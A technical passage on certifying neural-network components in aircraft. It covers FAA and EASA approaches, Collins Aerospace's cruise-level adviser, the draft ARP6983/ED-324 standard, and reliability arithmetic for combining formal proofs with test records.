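Engineers can also prove properties of the aircraft without analysing the network. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes a monitor that watches for unsafe behaviour and switches to a simpler, safe alternative. Ideally, formal methods would then show that this arrangement keeps the system within safe limits whatever the network does.

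Suppose an aircraft taxis at no more than 3 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. A monitor applies the brakes when the measured offset exceeds 4 metres, and the measurement is accurate to within 1 metre. The brakes take half a second to act and then slow the aircraft by 1.5 metres per second every second. Before stopping, it travels at most

3 × 0.5 + 3² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 4.5 metres.

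Even if the aircraft moves directly sideways, it stops within 4 + 1 + 4.5 = 9.5 metres of the centreline. This calculation would hold even for a network that steered at random, so it provides no evidence that the network can follow a centreline. That ability still matters, because an aircraft that keeps braking needlessly is not much use.

Cima and colleagues discuss a similar taxiing system, which stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far off course, if a conventional vision program gives a different result from the network, or if the images differ too much from the training data. They accept that this design can work but raise several objections. Stopping may be dangerous on a runway where another aircraft is about to land. Recognising danger can be as hard as the original task, in which case the monitor needs as much assurance as the network. Switching between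 controllers can introduce new faults.

They conclude that the network, its filter and its check for unfamiliar pictures should together keep a high assurance level, even if a fallback is added. They also note that EASA does not recognise ASTM F3269-17, the industry standard for such designs, as an acceptable means of compliance, but leave open whether an applicant might one day get some credit for a monitor.

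Their objections are stronger for landing than for taxiing. An aircraft in the air cannot stop, so the fallback has to be something like climbing away for another attempt, which needs fuel, clear airspace and a controller able to fly the manoeuvre. The monitor also needs the runway's position from a source other than the network. Satellite navigation could provide this, but a camera is most valuable when satellite navigation is unavailable, so the monitor would fail when the aircraft most depended on the network.

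## A cruise-level adviser and the American case-by-case route

For its first attempt to certify a learned component, Collins Aerospace chose a much easier task than finding a runway. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. The best altitude depends on weight, wind and other factors, and usually rises as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. A conventional algorithm can calculate it, but Bezzecchi and colleagues describe that algorithm as computationally intensive, so Collins used a small neural network instead.

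The pilot is free to ignore the suggestion, and the main effect of a poor one is probably wasted fuel. The function is therefore level D, the lowest level for which DO-178C sets any objectives. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, told an industry audience that the function gave pilots no new capability and that Collins chose it to try out the certification path. Collins spent more than a year working on that path with the FAA.

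Collins also avoided the hardest problems because the software was Level D. At this level, DO-178C does not require structural coverage or tests against low-level requirements, neither of which provides useful evidence about a neural network. The conventional algorithm presumably helped too, since engineers can run it on the ground to get the right answer for a test case.

### What Collins and the FAA agreed

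The FAA handles novel questions like this one through issue papers. An issue paper records a question on a particular project that existing guidance does not settle, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and the solution they agree on.

Collins started the process with a white paper that covered three subjects:

- the design of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain (ODD)
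- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy, reliability and the advisory function's own criteria.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded this in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. Although the network was only one part of a larger program, the FAA did not relax the requirements.

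Bezzecchi and colleagues do not say how much of the evidence was testing, analysis or proof, but they list only test results as verification evidence and mention no proof. One of them, Cofer, works at Collins and has promoted formal methods for years, so they would probably have mentioned a proof if the agreement had depended on one. Relying on tests also fits Cofer's earlier proposal that an authority could treat a level D network as a black box.

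A proof may well have been possible, since verifiers now routinely handle small networks with a few physical inputs. But at level D it would have added work, and Collins could already provide any evidence it would have replaced.

### Approvals so far

After agreeing with the FAA on a means of compliance, a manufacturer still has to build the equipment and show that it complies before the FAA can approve it. Ford told the panel that Collins had "proved it could be done", referring to the certification path. Neither Ford nor Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that the FAA had approved equipment containing the network.

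In Europe, several aircraft and equipment manufacturers had applied to EASA by then, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In September 2026, Ryan described EASA's rulemaking and a competition among ten AI systems, including a cockpit program that helps crews compare their options, but mentioned no approved product. This is weak evidence of a delay, since a short conference report may leave out approvals.

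Whether a learned component was flying before these projects depends on what counts as learned. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) stated that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. In the same year, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* described the risk models in ACAS X as "developed through machine learning". If dynamic programming on an encounter model counts as machine learning, the FAA had accepted a standard for a learned component before it agreed on anything with Collins. But the ACAS X tables were not trained on examples, as a neural network is, and their acceptance did not settle what evidence a network needs.

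### The FAA's roadmap

The Collins project follows the approach in the roadmap, which the FAA signed in July 2024. The agency wants to use its existing requirements and methods where they are adequate, and to develop new ones from experience with real projects. Its rules already require a system to perform its intended function and to keep the effects of failures acceptable. The FAA expects those rules to be enough for what it calls learned AI, which does not change after training. It gives lower priority to learning AI, which keeps changing in service.

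In the roadmap, the FAA also warns against treating AI as a person. It argues that a program can do the work of an autopilot but cannot be a copilot, because only people and companies can be responsible for a design.

The FAA splits the assurance of a network into two steps. The first is to treat the trained model as a mathematical function and evaluate whether it is good enough. The second is to check the software that calculates this function. The FAA considers the second step entirely traditional work, so only the first requires new methods.

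Applicants should begin with low-risk uses. For small drones, the FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate even for a system whose failure could cause a loss of control. This would let the agency learn about failures that endanger the aircraft without putting passengers at risk.

Individual issue papers would gradually lead to general guidance. The FAA planned to publish position papers on common uses in early 2026 but had set no date for the advisory circulars that would follow. It thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

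Proof appears in the roadmap mainly as a research topic. The FAA wants to find out how well formal and numerical methods can analyse a network during and after training, and scheduled an assessment of numerical methods for mid-2026. It also suggests extensive stress tests of the network, followed by more tests of the system and the aircraft.

### Six characteristics of a finished model

The roadmap does not list the measurements an applicant has to make. In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that applicants will have to write requirements based on these characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them.

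The last column applies them to an invented cruise-level adviser that takes the aircraft's weight as its only input and outputs an altitude in feet. Its ODD covers weights from 50 to 75 tonnes.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the modelling data | Never more than 150 feet from the algorithm's answer |
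| Behaviour | The output inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Inside, more weight gives a lower altitude; at 80 tonnes, the network still outputs a number |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | An average of 90 feet over 1,000 new flights |
| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the output is | 95 per cent confidence that the true average is between 85 and 95 feet |
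| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | At most 400 feet per tonne |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Data at every whole tonne except 71 and 72 |

The confidence range assumes that the errors have a standard deviation of about 80 feet, which gives a margin of 1.96 × 80 ÷ √1,000, or about 5 feet. The range bounds only the average error.

Precision, sensitivity and completeness together can limit every error, by the same kind of sum that Alsmeier and colleagues use. Suppose the conventional algorithm's answer changes by at most 300 feet per tonne. Where the data points are one tonne apart, no weight is more than half a tonne from the nearest one. The network and the algorithm can then differ by at most

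150 + (400 + 300) × 0.5 = 500 feet.

Between 70 and 73 tonnes, the nearest data point can be 1.5 tonnes away, so the limit rises to

150 + (400 + 300) × 1.5 = 1,200 feet.

These limits apply to every weight from 50 to 75 tonnes, tested or not, but only if the network's output never changes by more than 400 feet per tonne. A solver can prove such a maximum for a small network. An engineer could instead estimate it by changing the weight slightly in a few thousand tests, but could miss a narrow range of weights where the output changes faster. The FAA's definition of sensitivity allows either kind of evidence, so an applicant and the agency would have to agree which one is sufficient.

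### The finished product or the way it was made

Five of the six characteristics describe the model itself, and the sixth, data completeness, describes the data used to build it. Pham (2025), who works in the FAA's Office of Senior Technical Experts, explains in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* why the FAA puts so much weight on the finished product. Engineers derive a component's requirements from the system around it, whatever method the developer will use to build it. Pham argues that checking those requirements should not depend on the method either.

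The American trade association AIA takes a similar position. It wants authorities to evaluate AI by its role in the whole system and to set no higher safety requirements than for a conventional system with the same risks. That is reasonable as a safety requirement, but systems with the same requirement can still need different evidence, because a network lacks the traceability that supports the tests of a conventional program.

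EASA puts more emphasis on how developers select the data and train the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the manager of its AI programme, who thinks machine learning forces a change from traditional development assurance towards "an assurance on the learning". The argument is that final tests cannot find every error, so the authority also needs evidence that the developers worked in a way likely to prevent or expose errors. Conventional software certification relies on the same reasoning.

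The strength of that argument depends on the level. About 3,000 error-free hours would support the limit for a minor failure condition with 95 per cent confidence, compared with three billion for a catastrophic one. This rough comparison suggests that measuring the product may be enough for the cruise-level adviser, while a system that lands an aircraft needs other support, either from its development process or from proof.

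The FAA has a good reply, though. A company can document its data and training perfectly and still be unable to explain the weights, so a good process is weaker evidence about a network than about conventional code.

In practice, the two authorities are closer than this dispute suggests. Collins had to describe its data and training to the FAA, and EASA requires tests of the finished model. EASA also handles early applications individually, through special conditions and certification review items. The authorities differ more in the order of work. EASA wanted usable guidance before it approved the first applications, while the FAA doubts that a single guideline could define the right evidence for every use.

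EASA's approach of writing objectives first gives companies earlier notice of what they need to produce, but the agency has little experience of applying those objectives when it writes them. The FAA can fit its requirements to a real product, but the next applicant may not know in advance what the agency will accept. The FAA concedes that this uncertainty is a barrier to bringing products to market. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that both authorities publish more detailed papers on common uses.

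### Formal methods in the American research

NASA's advice to the FAA gives formal methods a clearer role than the roadmap does. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list the evidence they consider relevant and necessary for networks that stay fixed after supervised training. The list includes the use of formal methods to specify, analyse and check properties, alongside evidence on data, performance and the conversion of the model into software.

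In FRET, one of the tools they describe, engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English with an exact logical meaning. For the invented adviser, a requirement might be that whenever the weight exceeds 70 tonnes, the suggested altitude must be below 37,000 feet. This reduces the risk that the formula given to a solver differs from what the engineer meant, a problem that DO-333 leaves to reviews and analyses.

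Agogino and colleagues leave it to a later revision to decide how much evidence is sufficient at each assurance level. An applicant who wants to submit a proof can therefore use their list as support, but cannot tell from it how many tests the proof could replace.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an FAA-sponsored project that ran from 2021 to 2024, concentrates on other protections. Its summary highlights run-time assurance (a monitor with a backup) and contingency management (what the aircraft does when something goes wrong). It does not mention formal methods. It recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, which seems to go further than the FAA's preference for existing ones.

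The roadmap includes a difficult question about run-time assurance: if a backup can guarantee safe behaviour, why is it not the main system? For a cruise-level adviser, the answer could be that the conventional algorithm is reliable but slow.

The FAA and NASA are also studying a more general alternative to DO-178C called the Overarching Properties. An applicant using it would argue for three things:

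- Intent: the specified behaviour is what the users of the system actually need.
- Correctness: the system behaves as specified in the foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the system beyond the specified behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Either a test or a proof can support such an argument. The roadmap calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI, which is understandable because nobody can identify the weights that serve no requirement.

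Paul and colleagues tried the approach on a level D function before moving to their hypothetical level A system for lining up with a runway. They argue that a network's behaviour has to be connected to the hazards of the whole aircraft rather than analysed in isolation. They wrote some of the requirements in a formal language, which makes the requirements precise but does not prove that a network meets them. Their study, published in July 2026, is research and not FAA policy.

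### The joint standard

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a standard that both authorities could accept. It is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee wants it to do for learned components what DO-178C does for ordinary software, so that a company could prepare one set of evidence for both authorities.

The plan in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is to add a layer between the existing system standards and those for software and hardware. Like EASA, the committee treats a learned constituent as a single unit. The standard covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, as well as air traffic management. Its first issue applies only to models that are trained on labelled examples and do not change in service, and it excludes information security and human factors.

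The standard also stops at level C, so an applicant cannot use it if the usual hazard assessment gives level A or B. The committee presents this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee's members, who include representatives of the authorities, have not agreed on initial guidance for the two highest levels. A company that wants to certify a learned component at level A in the United States would therefore need an issue paper even after the standard is published.

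The drafts cover formal methods. In March 2025, EUROCAE released a video in which Cofer discussed their use in the standard (EUROCAE, 2025). But the committee's overview that August focused on data, performance thresholds and acceptable errors and did not mention them. Formal methods are probably one possible means of verification, and the first issue seems unlikely to require them for components at level C or below.

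Neither authority is fully satisfied with the standard. EASA is mainly worried about timing, because it needs the standard for the rules it is writing under the EU AI Act. It also wants the standard to reflect experience from a wide range of projects. The FAA objects that the standard concentrates on development processes and includes too little on evaluating the deployed component.

EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called ED-324 a "Process Standard", but the document's current title refers to "Development and Assurance considerations". The change might be a response to the FAA's objection, or it may only follow convention, since the full title of DO-178C also uses "considerations".

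Publication has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE once gave a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026 and was still working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 and lists the document as a draft. Supporting information and worked examples are due six months later, along with a study of what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning. Early users may therefore have to interpret the standard without the worked examples.

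Until both authorities accept a common standard, a manufacturer that sells in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the added cost would probably keep machine learning out of many aircraft. They propose joint pilot projects and greater use of the existing agreement under which the FAA and EASA recognise each other's findings. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the agencies agreed in June to harmonise their approval of advanced technologies and speed up the introduction of automated flight decks, with regular reviews by their leaders.

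## How a test record and a proof can be added together

Neither the FAA nor EASA has said how many tests a proof could replace. Researchers in software reliability have worked on this question since the early 1990s, when the British nuclear industry had to assess software that shuts down a reactor. They distinguish the probability that the software contains a dangerous fault from the probability that it fails if it contains one. A proof is mainly evidence about the first probability, while a test record is mainly evidence about the second.

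### What a clean test record can show

If a component fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). This is 5 per cent when λt is about 3. After t hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below

3 ÷ t.

A thousand failure-free hours support an upper limit of 0.003 failures per hour. Showing that a component meets the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure condition would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

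Testing many copies at once still takes too long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they tested one unit, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 units at once.

Two other shortcuts work no better. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. In a well-known experiment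 with 27 versions and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than if their failures had been independent.

Testing can run faster than real time only if a computer can process inputs faster than the system receives them in use. If a function receives one input a day and a computer can process each in a tenth of a second, the ten-hour target takes 1.3 years to test. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs per second, so testing it at that speed would save no time.

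Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that an assessor who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it about an even chance of running another t hours without failing.

Even these modest results require realistic tests. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) requires each test case to be as likely in the test as in operation, and engineers to have a reliable way of recognising a wrong answer. A record without failures on one set of simulated ACAS X encounters, for instance, might not predict performance on another.

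The tests also have to be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that if they might not be, more failure-free testing can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. In an invented example, an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a component fails in one of every 10,000 tests and that the tests are independent. The assessor gives a 1 per cent chance to the component failing in one of every 100 conditions and the tests all repeating a single condition. The component then passes 100,000 tests. The chance of this was 0.005 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the second, so the assessor should now be more than 99 per cent sure that the second case is true.

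A component that never fails would also have passed every test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a reactor protection system that an assessor is already 70 per cent sure has no faults. Passing more tests then cannot eventually destroy the assessor's confidence.

### What a proof adds

Rushby, in *What Does V&V Achieve?*, splits the probability of failure into two factors:

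probability of failure = probability that a fault exists × probability of failure if it does.

The usual approach assumes that a fault exists, which sets the probability of a fault to 1. Any evidence that lowers this probability also lowers the limit on the failure rate. Suppose 300,000 failure-free hours support a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour if a fault exists, and an assessor judges that there is a 1 in 100 chance of a fault despite a proof. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testing alone would need 30 million failure-free hours to support that figure.

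This multiplication is too simple, because the tests are also evidence of whether a fault exists. They would probably have exposed a fault that causes frequent failures, but could easily have missed one that causes very rare failures. The assessor also has no good way to know how often an unknown fault would cause failures.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids guessing. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, and the method searches every probability distribution consistent with them for the one that gives the worst result. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe a simple case in which the assessor states only the probability that the software has no faults. The worst possible fault is then one that would cause about one failure in t hours, the length of the test.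 It is frequent enough to matter and still has a 37 per cent chance of staying hidden. If the doubt before testing is q and is small, the expected failure rate after t failure-free hours is at most about

q × 0.37 ÷ t.

| Doubt before testing that the software is fault-free | Failure-free hours for an expected rate of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 million |
| 1% | 3.7 million |
| 0.1% | 370,000 |
| 0.01% | 37,000 |

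These figures are far below three billion hours, but they apply to the average failure rate rather than a 95 per cent limit. If the doubt about the proof is 1 per cent, the software is probably perfect but has a small chance of being much worse than 10⁻⁹ per hour. An authority might reasonably refuse to average those two possibilities, since every aircraft of the type would carry the same fault.

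*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses this reasoning to explain how testing can support the certification of airliners at all. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that a system has no critical faults, and the system has run for n hours without failure, the worst-case method gives a chance of about 96 per cent that the next 10 × n hours will also be free of critical failures. With no prior knowledge, the chance would be only about 9 per cent.

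The whole fleet of one aircraft type might fly ten million hours, so a million hours of testing would be enough on this basis. Bloomfield and Rushby add that 10,000 hours might be enough. The early service record could supply the rest, because a few aircraft build up experience before the fleet grows. But the airline would then be gathering that evidence with passengers on board.

The tests raise the assessor's confidence only from 95 to 96 per cent, so the result depends mostly on whether the assessor can justify the initial 95 per cent. Salako and Muhammad show how much the starting beliefs matter. To be 99 per cent sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly, an assessor with one standard prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands, while a more cautious assessor who commits to only part of that prior needs 46,861.

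A single failure proves that the software is not perfect. If the assessor's only stated belief was a probability of perfection, the worst-case method then gives no assurance about future demands, however many the software goes on to handle correctly. To regain assurance, the assessor needs separate evidence that the software is very reliable even though it is faulty.

This is a serious obstacle for most learned components. A network that misses a runway in 10 per cent of pictures is known to be imperfect, so the first factor, its probability of having a fault, is 1 and does not reduce the result. The method suits components that could plausibly be perfect, such as a small network with a safety net, which engineers have compared with a table on every rounded input. It may also suit a narrower claim about a larger network, such as a proved limit on its output. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues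 extend the theory to "quasi-perfect" software in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, but the runway network is far from quasi-perfect too.

### Pairing an unreliable component with a simple one

A designer can instead put a simple, possibly perfect component beside a complicated one. Littlewood and Rushby developed their theory for this arrangement, after Littlewood's work on the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The plant's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible that the system was perfect. It was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hardwired system could also shut down the reactor.

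Call the complicated channel A and the simple one B. The plant is in danger only if A fails on a demand and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, so it does not make A any more likely to fail on a particular demand. If both probabilities are known, the probability that the whole system fails is therefore at most

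probability that A fails × probability that B is imperfect.

This multiplication is not valid for two ordinary channels. A demand that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other, so their failures tend to coincide.

In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and an assessor's estimates may depend on each other. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the developers understood what the system had to do. If they did, A fails on one in 10,000 demands and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. If they did not, the figures are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The averages are about 0.0011 for A and 0.011 for B, and multiplying them gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The correct calculation multiplies within each case before averaging:

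0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴.

A misunderstood requirement may make a component's proof irrelevant and also lead testers to accept wrong answers. Combining the proof and the test record as if they were independent is therefore too optimistic, by a factor of eight.

Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to set aside a probability, C, for anything that could defeat both channels at once, and to add it to the product. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B, which gives

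10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand.

Half of the total comes from C, which no improvement to A or B can reduce. Guidance for British nuclear plants recommends the same 10⁻⁵ as a limit on such claims. For a function that must act only once in 10,000 flight hours, the result would still be 2 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Flight-control software works continuously, so this reduction does not apply to it.

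Littlewood and Povyakalo offer an alternative that needs neither C nor an assumption of independence. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that A fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands, and 90 per cent confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The 10⁻⁸ is the product of the two bounds, and the 15 per cent doubt is the sum of the assessor's doubts about A and B. Confidence of 85 per cent is low for a claim that an aircraft depends on.

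The same reasoning applies to a monitor for a learned component. For the taxiing aircraft with an automatic brake, channel A could be the vision network, with a failure rate measured in tests, and channel B could be the simple, proved braking monitor. Littlewood and Rushby also count the harm from unnecessary alarms, which here would mean needless stops.

### Where doubt about a proof enters

An assessor has to estimate the probability that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible but admit that nobody has experience in assessing them. They also warn that software with a valid proof may still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) lists the hazards to formal verification and proposes relative weights that an assessor could give them.

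The earlier cases contain examples of four such hazards, each of which calls for different tests.

| Source of doubt | Example | Tests that could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong property | The ACAS Xu networks satisfied property 3 but still caused collisions | Whole encounters, judged by whether the aircraft stay apart |
| Wrong model of the world | The ACAS Xa theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the intruder's position | Flight tests, and simulations with sensor noise |
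| Unsound tool | Cgdtest "proved" a false property of a bearing-life network | Searches for violations of proved properties, and trials of the tool on networks with known violations |
| Code that differs from the model | Rounding or translation changes the outputs | The original test set, run again on the avionics computer |

Suppose an assessor puts these doubts at 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 per cent. The probability that at least one of the problems exists is no more than their sum, 1 per cent. A verified proof checker could remove almost all the doubt about the tool, but the sum would still be about 0.9 per cent. Much of the recent research on neural network verifiers concerns the tool, which may be one of the smaller sources of doubt for a simple network.

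A mistake in the property being proved is particularly hard to find, because tests derived from the same requirement will contain the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel-control computer in charge was calculating the right pump commands but could not send them. A separate computer could detect low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both fuel-control computers had failed. The same misconception about how to judge a computer's health had put the wrong computer in charge and disabled the warning. A proof that each program met its own requirements might well have succeeded.

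They conclude that a monitor should check properties taken from the safety argument for the whole system, such as how much fuel each tank holds. For collision avoidance, the equivalent property is the distance between the aircraft rather than the advisory given in one situation.

A proof covers only its stated inputs, which affects where engineers should test. Suppose a proof covers 99 per cent of the encounters an aircraft will meet, and 300,000 random test encounters produce no failure. Only about 3,000 of them fall outside the proved set, so the upper limit on the failure rate there is 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in 1,000. Such encounters are 1 per cent of the total, so they could contribute up to 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ to the overall failure probability, the same limit that testing alone would have given. If the engineers had run all 300,000 encounters outside the proved set, this limit would have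 been 10⁻⁷. They would still need some tests inside the set in case the proof is wrong.

### Arguments instead of arithmetic

Many safety engineers prefer to combine evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument like the 120-element one for the compressed ACAS Xu design. In *What Use Is Verified Software?*, Rushby distinguishes evidence that supports different claims, such as a field trial for user acceptance and a proof for an algorithm, from a multi-legged case, in which several pieces of evidence support the same claim. A proof and a test campaign are useful legs if each covers the other's weaknesses, but much less useful if both depend on the same mistaken requirement.

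A common criticism is that a persuasive argument can leave out awkward facts. Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, tries to prevent this by recording defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or the argument for it might be wrong. One defeater for a collision-avoidance proof would be that real intruder aircraft turn. The developers have to answer it, perhaps with simulations of turning intruders, or admit that it remains. The framework's founding paper, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), reports that conventional assurance cases had served traditional systems well but were "floundering" with autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

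An authority still has to decide how much confidence a finished case deserves. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple score that counts how many of the known defeaters the developers have resolved. A case with eight of ten resolved scores 8|10. The method does not define how much confidence that score represents, and either of the two unresolved defeaters could invalidate the case.

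Adding up the doubt about each piece of evidence becomes less useful as a case grows. If a case relies on 20 pieces of evidence with a 1 per cent doubt about each, confidence in the conclusion is still at least 80 per cent. With 100 pieces, that guaranteed minimum falls to zero. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose a new method based on how the case breaks down its claims. They describe the method as simple, systematic and sound.

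*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns general AI systems rather than avionics, finds significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can reliably put an absolute probability on a safety case. In a study of 19 practitioners that it cites, at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. The paper still uses the framework, because comparisons between parts of a case may be informative even if the final probability is not. Making such comparisons seems the best use of the arithmetic for now. An assessor who distrusts the total of 1 per cent in the earlier example can still see that the choice of property deserves more work than the proof tool.

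### From a safety target to an error rate

For networks with a known error rate, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts from the safety target and calculates how many errors the network may make. Its example is a network that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Under the safety assessment, the network may miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

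The system reports a sign if the network detects it in at least six of 12 pictures, so it fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the misses are independent and the network misses the sign in 10 per cent of pictures, the probability of failure is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The system could meet its target with a miss rate of up to 12.4 per cent. Pai calculates, using the same inequality as EASA's generalisation bounds, that checking the network's error rate with a suitable margin takes 26,393 independent samples.

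Pai acknowledges that successive pictures of one sign are not independent. A network that missed every picture of one sign in ten and no pictures of the others would still miss only 10 per cent of pictures, but the system would fail at 10 per cent of signs, 500 times the allowed rate. Pai therefore uses the calculation only to set requirements and says that engineers must verify them with realistic, correlated data. By the rule for failure-free testing, 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure would support the target directly. Such a test would be expensive, but it is possible because the failure condition is only minor.

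Pai's calculation doesn't use a proof, although a proof could support part of it. For instance, engineers could prove that the conventional program reports a sign whenever at least six of the 12 detections are positive. They would still have to get the network's error rate from tests.

### Whether an authority would accept the calculation

No aviation authority appears to have given certification credit for multiplying the degree of doubt about a proof by a failure rate from testing. Pai notes that the current software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. A learned component would be an exception, since EASA already wants its measured performance to feed into the safety assessment. Including those test results still does not quantify doubt about a proof.

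Littlewood and Rushby suggest that aviation already relies on this idea without doing the calculation. They interpret the work that DO-178B requires as evidence that software may be perfect. This would explain why authorities accept level A software in functions with a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹, although nobody has measured a rate that low. The software's long safety record makes this explanation plausible for conventional programs. Learned components have no comparable record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that machine learning makes operational testing more important because it rules out most of the established ways to gain assurance.

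Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that standards are unlikely to make quantifying reliability an objective, because engineers can do it in some cases but probably not in all. Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, thinks companies that only follow the standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk. An applicant could still include the calculation as supporting analysis, but would have to meet the authority's other objectives in full.
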